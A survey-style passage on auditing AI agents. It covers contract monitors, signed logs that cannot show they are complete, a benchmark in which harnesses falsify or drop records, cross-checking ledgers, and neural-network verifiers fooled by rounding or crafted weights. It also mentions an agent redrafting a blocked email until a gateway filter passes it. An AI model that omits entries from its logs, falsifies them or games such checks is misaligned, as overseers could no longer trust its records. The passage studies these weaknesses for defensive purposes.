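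The effect of shared failures depends on how the firm arranges its agents. In a chain where both agents must succeed, shared failures help because fewer tasks are affected when both agents fail on the same ones. Multiplying the two agents' success rates predicts that 38% of tasks will succeed, but 60% did. Bhardwaj had originally warned that this method would overestimate success for agents that share a model, but here it underestimated it. Shared failures do harm when one agent serves as a backup for another. A firm that assumed the agents' failures were independent would expect both to fail on 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%.

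Dropping the assumption may leave no useful guarantee. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, they could all fail on different tasks, and the chain would never succeed. The follow-up paper narrows the range by measuring how often pairs and groups of three succeed together, then calculating the lowest success rate for the chain consistent with those measurements. On 717 tasks with four agents, the measurements for pairs alone guaranteed a success rate of at least 25%, and adding groups of three raised this to 41%. The observed rate was 53%. A firm that can run all its agents on the same tasks can count the joint successes directly, which for these data would guarantee about 50%. Both kinds of guarantee apply only to the kind of task, model versions and arrangement of agents tested.

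### What a better test would need

A better experiment would test the rules and the monitor separately by comparing four groups of agents: one with the rules in its instructions, one with the monitor, one with both, and one with neither. This would show whether enforcement adds anything to telling the model the rules. For hard constraints, the monitor should block violations instead of only logging them.

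The scoring would need to be identical in every group. Code should check whatever it can, and people should check a sample of the rest without knowing which group a reply came from. Reporting results for each constraint would show whether one faulty check accounted for most of the violations. The researchers should also separately count checks that failed to run, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* now does. They should measure how many tasks the agents completed, because an agent can avoid many violations by doing very little.

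The experiment would also need more sessions, because p is the probability that a whole session contains no hard violation. The tables report average compliance per turn instead. Even if all 30 of a model's sessions with a contract were clean, up to about 10% of future sessions could still contain a hard violation (at 95% confidence). Showing that p is at least 0.99 with the same confidence would take 299 sessions, all of them clean. To test the drift equation, the researchers would have to continue the sessions until drift levelled off and also measure drift without a contract.

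No independent team appears to have replicated the experiments. Kaul and colleagues mention the framework's drift limits and statistical guarantees when comparing it with AgentBound, but do not test them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* restates the original single-agent results without rerunning the experiments, and notes that the drift equation remains untested there.

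## Is a log enough if the audited party writes it?

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the same software enforced the contracts and counted the violations, so readers cannot tell whether the odd totals came from the agents or from the counting. An auditor of a deployed agent has a similar problem, because the harness that runs the agent also writes the log, and a fault in the harness can corrupt the evidence of that fault.

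Researchers disagree about how far cryptography solves this problem. Nian and colleagues propose a scale on which a signed log has the highest level of integrity. Kaul and colleagues offer AgentBound's countersigned receipts as a basis for independent checks long after a run. Others argue that such logs prove only what their writer chose to record. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that a compromised or faulty agent can omit, alter or invent entries in its own log. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Auditable Agents*, now hold that even a signed log needs separate evidence that nothing is missing.

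Signed logs constrain a dishonest firm. If the client receives a checkpoint every evening, the firm has to decide that same day what to leave out, usually before anyone has complained. It also cannot later remove an entry that proves embarrassing. But a firm could decide in advance never to log unapproved emails, and a faulty harness could omit the same emails by accident.

### Integrity and completeness

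A hash chain gives evidence of a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but not of its completeness, meaning that it contains every relevant event. Financial auditors already make a similar distinction, testing separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the books record every event that did.

A log can lose entries even when the party writing it is honest. *No Decision Without a Record* tested a policy server that decides whether each tool call may run and adds the decision to a hash chain in a database. In one configuration, the database reported an entry as saved shortly before writing it to disk. The experimenters crashed this database in five runs. The log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, and every chain still verified. The paper gives the example of an agent that refunds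 $450 just before such a crash, so the customer has the money but the log is missing the entry and looks intact.

In its normal configuration, the server returns a decision only after saving its log entry to disk. Across 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that a client had received. This safeguard limits speed. On a laptop, the server handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so an auditor cannot assume that a recorded permission led to an action. The experiments assume that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the server, so they address entries that the system loses but not entries that somebody withholds.

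### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

According to Zhao and colleagues, an auditor can check the firm's promise that "a person approves every external email" only if somebody first specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

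They adapt this from professional assurance work, in which an accountant confirms before starting that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The firm's promise becomes the narrower claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with P-7, version 3. The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

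The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records cover every email in scope and that each email complied. It is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. If the violation is a missing grant, the auditor also needs to know that the grant log is complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

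Zhao and colleagues apply these verdicts to five sets of evidence, which they invented for teaching.

| Evidence | Finding on the email | March claim on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | None, because settings do not record emails | Undecidable |
| B. For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the user approved the grant four seconds before delivery | Complied | Undecidable until the auditor matches every other email |
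| C. For another email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged a delivery, but the grant log has no matching grant | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
| D. The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log while moving its storage | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E. The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email | Undecidable |

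In state C, the user may really have clicked "confirm". The email still violates P-7, which requires a grant from the authorisation server, and the only record of the click comes from the agent's own interface. The finding does not show that the user did not intend to send the email.

In state D, reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the missing hour of the log might have contained the grant. The auditor can still criticise the firm for losing the record.

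State E shows why a verified log may not settle the claim. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route the harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's email account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent was responsible.

### Why an omitted email leaves the log unchanged

Zhao and colleagues prove that no log written only by the audited party can support the March claim. Their model makes these assumptions:

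- The audited party consists of the agent and the team that runs it. It writes and may sign its own log. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

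They call a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's signed log, which lists emails a and b. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In one possible history of March, the agent sent only a and b, each with a valid grant. The claim is true.
2. In another possible history, the agent also sent email c without a grant, and the harness did not log it. The claim is false.
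3. The harness wrote the same entries in both histories, so the hashes, signatures and checkpoints are also the same.
4. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not. A sound rule has to answer "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Whenever the claim is true, there is another possible history in which the party commits one more violation and writes an identical log. To rule out that history, the auditor needs a record that the extra violation would have changed. If the violation is an email sent without a grant, the gateway's log would work, but the authorisation server's log would not, because such an email leaves no entry there.

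Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. In state C, the agent's log and the gateway's log both show that the email left the firm. If the authorisation server recorded every grant in the period and none covers this email, every history consistent with the records contains a violation. That verdict is correct even if all the other records for March are missing. The agent's own log can be good evidence against the firm, although it cannot clear the firm.

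The proof concerns certainty, a stricter standard than auditors usually apply. Professional auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error, and Zhao and colleagues leave both aside. A log from a well-tested harness may make omissions unlikely, which could be enough when little is at stake. Other evidence could also rule omissions out. For example, trusted hardware could attest that the machine ran a particular harness, and an auditor could inspect that harness's code to confirm that it logs every call. But the auditor would still need to know that the agent could not bypass the harness.

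A second record has the same weakness if the agent can bypass whoever writes it, so the conditions in the proof are necessary but not sufficient. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on records from real agents.

### Hearsay: testing the records that harnesses write

Dai and colleagues named their benchmark Hearsay after the courtroom rule that, as they put it, a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. They first surveyed the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgments and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that qualified.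 People did not recheck the judgments on this property, and the survey left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The experiments ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, using models from three companies. In one test, the researchers added a hash chain to the harness aider and made it falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a false statement that all the software tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false record.

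They also found a real fault in SWE-agent, another widely used harness. If a model makes several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had made, with no sign that anything was missing.

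An attentive reader might still notice that a record looked wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records: they removed an item, altered one or added a false one. They showed readers the original and altered versions separately.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
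| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was best at separating altered from genuine records but missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more by flagging many genuine records as well. The models understood the unaltered records well enough to name the software fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. The results apply to careful falsification, since the researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered version when shown both. A better reader might catch more of them, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

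### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have a party outside the audited system keep its own record of the same events. They used a separate program to keep a ledger of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An item that appears only in the ledger points to an omission from the harness's record, while an item that appears only in the harness's record points to an invented or altered entry.

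The main test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records: 29 of 30 omissions, all 19 inventions and 16 of 17 changes. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, although with this sample size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). The omissions it reported in 15 unaltered SWE-agent records were real, caused by the dropped tool calls. Under the same rules, the comparison later detected 52 of 56 alterations in records from two other harnesses, again with no false alarms on 56 unaltered records.

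In an earlier test, the researchers had to tune these rules by adding exceptions for text that a harness legitimately records but never sends to the model. With only the exceptions they had planned in advance, the comparison would have wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. A firm that applies the method to a new harness should expect false alarms at first. In a separate adversarial test, the researchers found a gap in the checks and closed it.

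A record of the model's traffic is not enough if the harness also deceives the model. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false result too. The ledger's record of processes still contained the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. Using this record exposed all 11 false results, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

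The evidence covers five harnesses and programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so it supports few conclusions about agents that work for days or deal mainly with people. The ledger also could not check the content of a run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model.

The most serious limit for accountability is that the ledger's operator, which in the email case would be the firm, must be honest. The ledger could protect the firm from a faulty harness, but the client would still have to trust the firm not to rewrite the ledger.

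### Who could be the second writer

The best choice depends on the claim, because each candidate witnesses different events.

| Second writer | What it could record in the email case | What it would miss | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Recipient, attachment hash and delivery time | Files that leave the firm by another route | The firm's IT team |
| Authorisation server | Each grant and the account that approved it | Whether the agent sent the email | The firm's identity team |
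| Model provider | The tool call that the model requested | Whether the harness carried it out unchanged | Another company |
| Service that receives the request | The request and its own response | Actions that do not involve the service | Often another company |

Zhao and colleagues count the gateway and the authorisation server as independent because other teams run them. This is reasonable for an internal auditor who wants to know whether the agent's team kept P-7. It is less convincing to a client in a dispute with the firm, because the firm controls all three teams.

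A model provider is outside the firm's control. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their main test, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, which receive replies as a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The client would also need the right to obtain these copies. If the dispute is over whether the provider swapped the model, the provider is an audited party too, and its copies have the same weakness as the firm's log.

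Figuera proposes that the service at the other end of each request should write the record. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents a signed token that contains the public key of its owner, the person or firm it acts for.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with hashes of the request and the response, encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the result.
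3. The service publishes the receipt in a public Merkle-tree log, where the owner can find it using the token.

Neither the agent nor the firm that runs it can forge such a receipt, because neither has the service's signing key. However, an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. The log's operator could also return only ten of the twenty receipts that match the owner's search, all with valid proofs, so the owner would face the completeness problem again. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs or downloading a whole log to search it locally.

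Adoption is a more immediate obstacle. When Figuera published the design in May 2026, no service issued these receipts, and Figuera acknowledged that services had no reason of their own to do so.

### Cost and privacy

Keeping a second record takes little computing. In Dai and colleagues' main test, the ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although their prototype stored 2.78 times as much. Routing model calls through the recording program added about a millisecond to each. Figuera measured 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create a receipt, not counting the time to send it to a public log. The organisational work is probably more demanding, because the firm has to block every way of bypassing the second writer, compare the records regularly and investigate the differences.

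A second record also creates another copy of sensitive data. A full ledger of model traffic includes every document the agent read, so anyone who stole it would not need the originals. If someone exercises a legal right to erasure, the firm has to remove their data from both records.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed for a verdict, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, the gateway could store the sender, recipient, attachment hash and time, but not the text of the email. This record could show whether the approval covered the right file, but it would not help settle a complaint that the text disclosed something confidential.

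Figuera's receipts keep their content secret even in a public log. Observers can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. This may reveal a firm's business relationships. If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the past receipts. Nian and colleagues regard cost and privacy as reasons to design evidence more carefully rather than to give up on auditability.

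### Recovering evidence from the text itself

Sometimes no log is available. An employee may paste an agent's answer into a report, for instance, and the report may later reach an auditor without any record of the run. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover which of several agents wrote each part of such a text. Their method, implicit execution tracing, builds on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words:

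1. Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent writes, the key slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others.
2. An auditor with a register of the keys moves a window along the finished text and calculates how well the tokens in it fit each agent's key.
3. Where the best-fitting agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary and assigns the text on each side to an agent.

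In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods that the researchers adapted to the task scored 74% to 84%, and language models given only the text scored less than 33%.

Finding the agent responsible for an error was much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a language model which agent had caused the failure. It identified the right agent in at most 4.2% of cases without the hidden signals and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them. With the names left in, it was right in 35% to 54% of cases. The signals may give an investigator a lead, but an accusation based on them would usually be wrong.

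The method can also trace text only from agents that added the signal as they wrote. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not study attackers who try to remove or forge it. In *Auditable Agents*, a later paper with some of the same authors, Nian and colleagues say that such recovery cannot check compliance with a policy or repair a falsified record, and is no substitute for good logging.

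Text watermarks are even less useful for actions. *TRACE* (2026) points out that most of the marked words disappear when an agent's decision becomes a tool call with a few fields, and that attribution depends on the record of actions. It therefore puts the signal in the agent's choice of actions. This works only when the agent has more than one suitable action, and often only one tool fits the task. In the email case, the agent had to use the mail tool and the client's address, which left little room for a signal. Neither method could recover the manager's approval, because no model generated it.

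## Do proofs reach the models and systems in use?

An auditor can recheck a proof no matter who produced it, but can check a doubtful log only against someone else's record of the same events. However, the proof has to cover the model that made the decision. Verifiers have handled small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, whereas the agent in the email case runs on a much larger language model. Most proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results.

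### What verifiers can solve

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In each instance, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove that the network has the property or find a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, according to Ladner and colleagues, a right answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore improves a team's score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right (0.9375 × 10 = 0.0625 × 150).

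Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 instances in the main track. The table shows the four with the highest scores.

| Tool | Instances solved | Share | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. An auditor would worry most about false proofs, but the published totals combine these with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had the most errors, 955, and its developer partly blames a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

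In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of one benchmark therefore planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. On the benchmark's 60 instances, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one wrongly, while Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and did not resolve the other seven. Two researchers had built Vibecheck in two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding agent, so writing a competitive verifier now takes much less labour.

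α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 instances without a wrong answer, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The benchmarks change from year to year, so the totals do not measure progress. ACAS Xu gives a better comparison. In 2017 its properties took Reluplex anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, thanks to faster hardware as well as better methods.

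### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot messages (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
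| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG16, caused no trouble, but the best-scoring tool failed to solve more than a third of the instances for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Language models are also transformers. Transformers multiply together values that both depend on the input, and they use softmax, so a verifier can't bound their outputs as tightly as those of a ReLU network. The size of the input set also matters. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the verifier has to consider only a small range of each.

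The choice of instances also affects the shares. The transformer benchmark excludes every instance that a simple method could prove and nearly all those for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so the 77 unsolved instances come from an unusually hard set. But its designers made the models shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and the models classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 to each colour value.

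Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Since no tool found a counterexample, a program that always answered "holds" would have received the same score.

Making a network more capable can make it harder to verify. Kaulen proposed a benchmark of image classifiers trained for robustness and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Widening one classifier raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time from 6.6% to 14.3%. With a training method designed for larger changes to the image, the wider version caused no more timeouts than the narrow one.

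### Proofs about language models

FlashProve can prove inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG16 and more than five million times as many as the bigger vision transformer. This is possible at such a size because a proof of inference covers one run on one prompt, while a proof of robustness has to cover every input in a set.

Lipschitz-based certification, which multiplies together one bound per layer, scales further than the methods that won the competition. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) notes that recent work has applied it to models with billions of parameters. However, the method certifies only robustness to small numerical changes. This is useful for images, where a tiny change to each pixel rarely alters what the picture shows. Text has no equally obvious equivalent,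 since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text. They do cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal from NeuralSAT's developers to verify large GPT models, the family of transformers behind ChatGPT.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a technique that explores the states a system can reach, to the text a model generates. PCTL is a logic for rules about probability, such as "with probability at least 0.99, no insult appears in the next 20 tokens". The check needs a bound because the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. With only ten candidates for each of 20 tokens, a single prompt has 10²⁰ continuations. A firm could use this check on a fixed prompt with a short answer. But an agent that reads new documents every day gets a new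 prompt each time, and a result for one prompt does not apply to another.

### When the proof is exact and the computer rounds

SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU, is

f(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

With exact arithmetic, f never falls as x rises, and a verifier could prove this. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a counterexample in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

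| x | x + 1 before rounding | x + 1 after rounding | f(x) as the computer calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The numbers the computer can store are further apart above 16 than below it, so it can store the second x exactly but has to round x + 1. It rounds up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small. The proof is correct for real numbers, but the program does not have the property.

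Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that somebody who designs a network's weights can make its behaviour depend heavily on errors as small as the eighth decimal place, which would seldom matter otherwise. They built digit classifiers whose behaviour changed with the precision of the arithmetic or the order in which the machine added numbers. The same network could classify 98.11% of test images correctly on one system and 0.11% on another. They tested eight well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which the competition winner builds. Each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the test networks, and all eight failed when the bad behaviour appeared only at a different precision from the one the verifier used.

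Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are right for the exact network, and practically sound if they are right for the network as it actually runs. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it would still be examining the exact network. A verifier could be practically sound if the deployed system always used a known precision and order of addition, and the verifier followed both. The methods that make language models repeatable by fixing the order of additions would also help here. The researchers also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which works with whole numbers and allows a firm limit on rounding errors. The whole-number model that Solberg built for cryptographic proofs takes a similar approach.

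Murray tested how often the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct with Dafny issues false certificates by accident. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found them only for changes to the image of about 0.000002 or less. An extensive search found none at the sizes of change that people normally certify. Murray then altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, which lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved nearly the same images, but now 24 of its certificates for one classifier were demonstrably false, as were 204 for the second and 370 for the third (between 0.25% and 7.9% of those it issued).

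Rounding is thus a minor risk for a company that verifies its own honestly trained network, but a more serious one for an auditor, because the company that wants the certificate usually supplies the weights. A certificate should at least specify the precision, hardware and software for which it holds, and the deployment log should record the same details so that the auditor can compare them.

### What the remedies cost

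Tobler and colleagues removed rounding from the certifier by calculating with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for a classifier of small colour photographs. Their proof also assumes that the network calculates exactly, which is why Murray could find false certificates without finding a bug in the certifier.

Murray's own certifier adds a safety margin for the network's rounding errors and needs only 19.5 seconds of preparation for the same classifier. It rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. The proof assistant Rocq has checked its mathematics, which applies to the real network, but the Python program that performs the calculation is unverified. Tobler and colleagues verified their code, but only for an idealised network.

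The safety margin also means that fewer images receive a certificate. For handwritten digits, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For the colour photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the developer first measured the rounding errors by running the network at higher precision. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier approved no images. This is a serious obstacle for language models because, as Manino and colleagues point out, specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

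An older tool, ERAN, can also account for rounding. Its 32-bit analysis verified 90.46% of the digit images, but at most 0.02% of the images for any of the other four classifiers Murray tried it on.

Developers could instead verify the program code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools account for the actual rounding in each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 examples, from single mathematical functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave the right verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Later versions have improved, though unevenly.

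Proof certificates guard against errors in the verifier, but the competition does not yet require them, so a tool can answer "holds" without supplying one. α,β-CROWN gave 1,982 such answers in 2026, none of which had to be independently checkable. Kaulen and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a long-term goal, and Ladner and colleagues repeat this a year later. The size of such proofs is a problem, and so is rounding. Even a valid certificate does not account for rounding errors if it describes the network in exact arithmetic.

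Counterexamples are easier to check, but they can depend on the computer too. In 2025, the organisers found some that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice. The tools gave 62 wrong answers in total when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The total rose because the organisers accepted more counterexamples, and each one could mean that another tool's proof was counted as wrong. SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds and does not prove it, gave most of the wrong answers under both rules.

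For 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input had to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. This check takes very little computation, even for large networks, because it runs the network only once. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different environment could still change the result in borderline cases.

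Counterexamples usually still hold in real code. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, they reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties. Evidence that a network is unsafe therefore carries over to deployment much more easily than evidence that it is safe.

### Small verified parts around a large model

Defenders of formal verification can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs to verify the language model. In the email case, they would verify only the short program that checks each email against P-7. The program compares recipients and hashes exactly, so rounding is not a problem, and the model's size does not matter.

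This reply succeeds for rules like P-7, provided that every email passes through the program. But the proof is only as good as the rules it starts from, and Xiao and colleagues' monitor let unsafe runs through because the rules had gaps.

Some verified parts could be small neural networks. The aerospace company Collins proposed a benchmark of three networks, each with at most 262,000 parameters, that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. Another benchmark covers controllers for simple machines and vehicles, using networks with at most 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The verifier has to show that a safety condition holds in every state within the permitted range, which is much stronger than robustness around a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 instances, half of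 them with a proof.

The safeNLP benchmark sets a harder test, which is to verify filters for language. It has two networks that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, produced variants with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and used the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each variant into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The best tools proved or disproved this for all 1,080 instances, but it was true for only 418 (39%).

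The 662 failures may overstate the danger, because a point inside the box need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The 418 proofs may give too much assurance, because a user may choose a paraphrase that the designers did not think of and whose numbers may fall outside the box. Sentence-BERT, the language model that turns the user's words into numbers, is itself unverified, so the guarantee covers only what happens after that step.

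## Can the rules that matter be written precisely enough to check?

The safeNLP benchmark has no mathematical definition of a medical question, so it gives the verifier a box around a few example sentences. The other methods need precise rules too. A monitor needs a test it can run on each tool call, and an auditor needs a policy that separates compliant actions from violations. Zhao and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot check the claim "our agent is safe" against any record, because the claim names no policy. If a firm writes the wrong rule, even a sound proof and an intact log will give it false assurance.

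### Two rules for the same email

P-7, the firm's approval policy, is a structural rule. A program can check it from recorded fields, and anyone who runs the check on the same records gets the same result.

The recipient's complaint concerns a different rule, that an email must not disclose anything confidential. Suppose the summary mentions that a supplier will close its Leeds factory in May. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the recipient already knew, what the firm had promised the supplier, and whether the news was public that morning. The log does not record these facts, and two lawyers who knew all of them might still disagree. Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot check semantic rules like this one, even when the auditor has every record.

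The firm could use a structural stand-in, such as having the gateway block any attachment that is labelled "confidential" or contains an eight-digit customer number. But if the agent summarises a labelled document, the summary is a new file without a label. If the summary also describes the customer as the only dairy in a named village instead of giving the customer's number, the email passes both tests and still reveals who the customer is. Yet the gateway would block a harmless email that quotes the recipient's own eight-digit invoice number.

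*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates such failures to Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for the measure. An agent optimises in this way when it redrafts a blocked email until the gateway accepts it, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

Formal safety research also uses proxies for safety. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and prove that safety in this sense conflicts with their definitions of trust and human-level capability. An agent that accurately quotes a confidential figure to a stranger has done nothing unsafe under their definition.

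### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Proofs are often hard to find, but a small program can check them, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, conclude that people could use the work of an AI they do not trust if it comes with a proof. They imagine hardware that would not operate without one. For example, a DNA synthesiser would check a proof of safety before making a sequence, which could stop a terrorist who already had an AI's design for a virus.

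Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023, they considered the last two the hardest. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro start with requirements that are easier to write, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and set aside complex ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct".

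Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, develop this into a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, given the world model.

P-7 needs almost no world model because it covers only what leaves the gateway. A rule that no email may lead to customer harm needs a detailed world model, because the harm depends on what the recipient does next. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

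| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the rule holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
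| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

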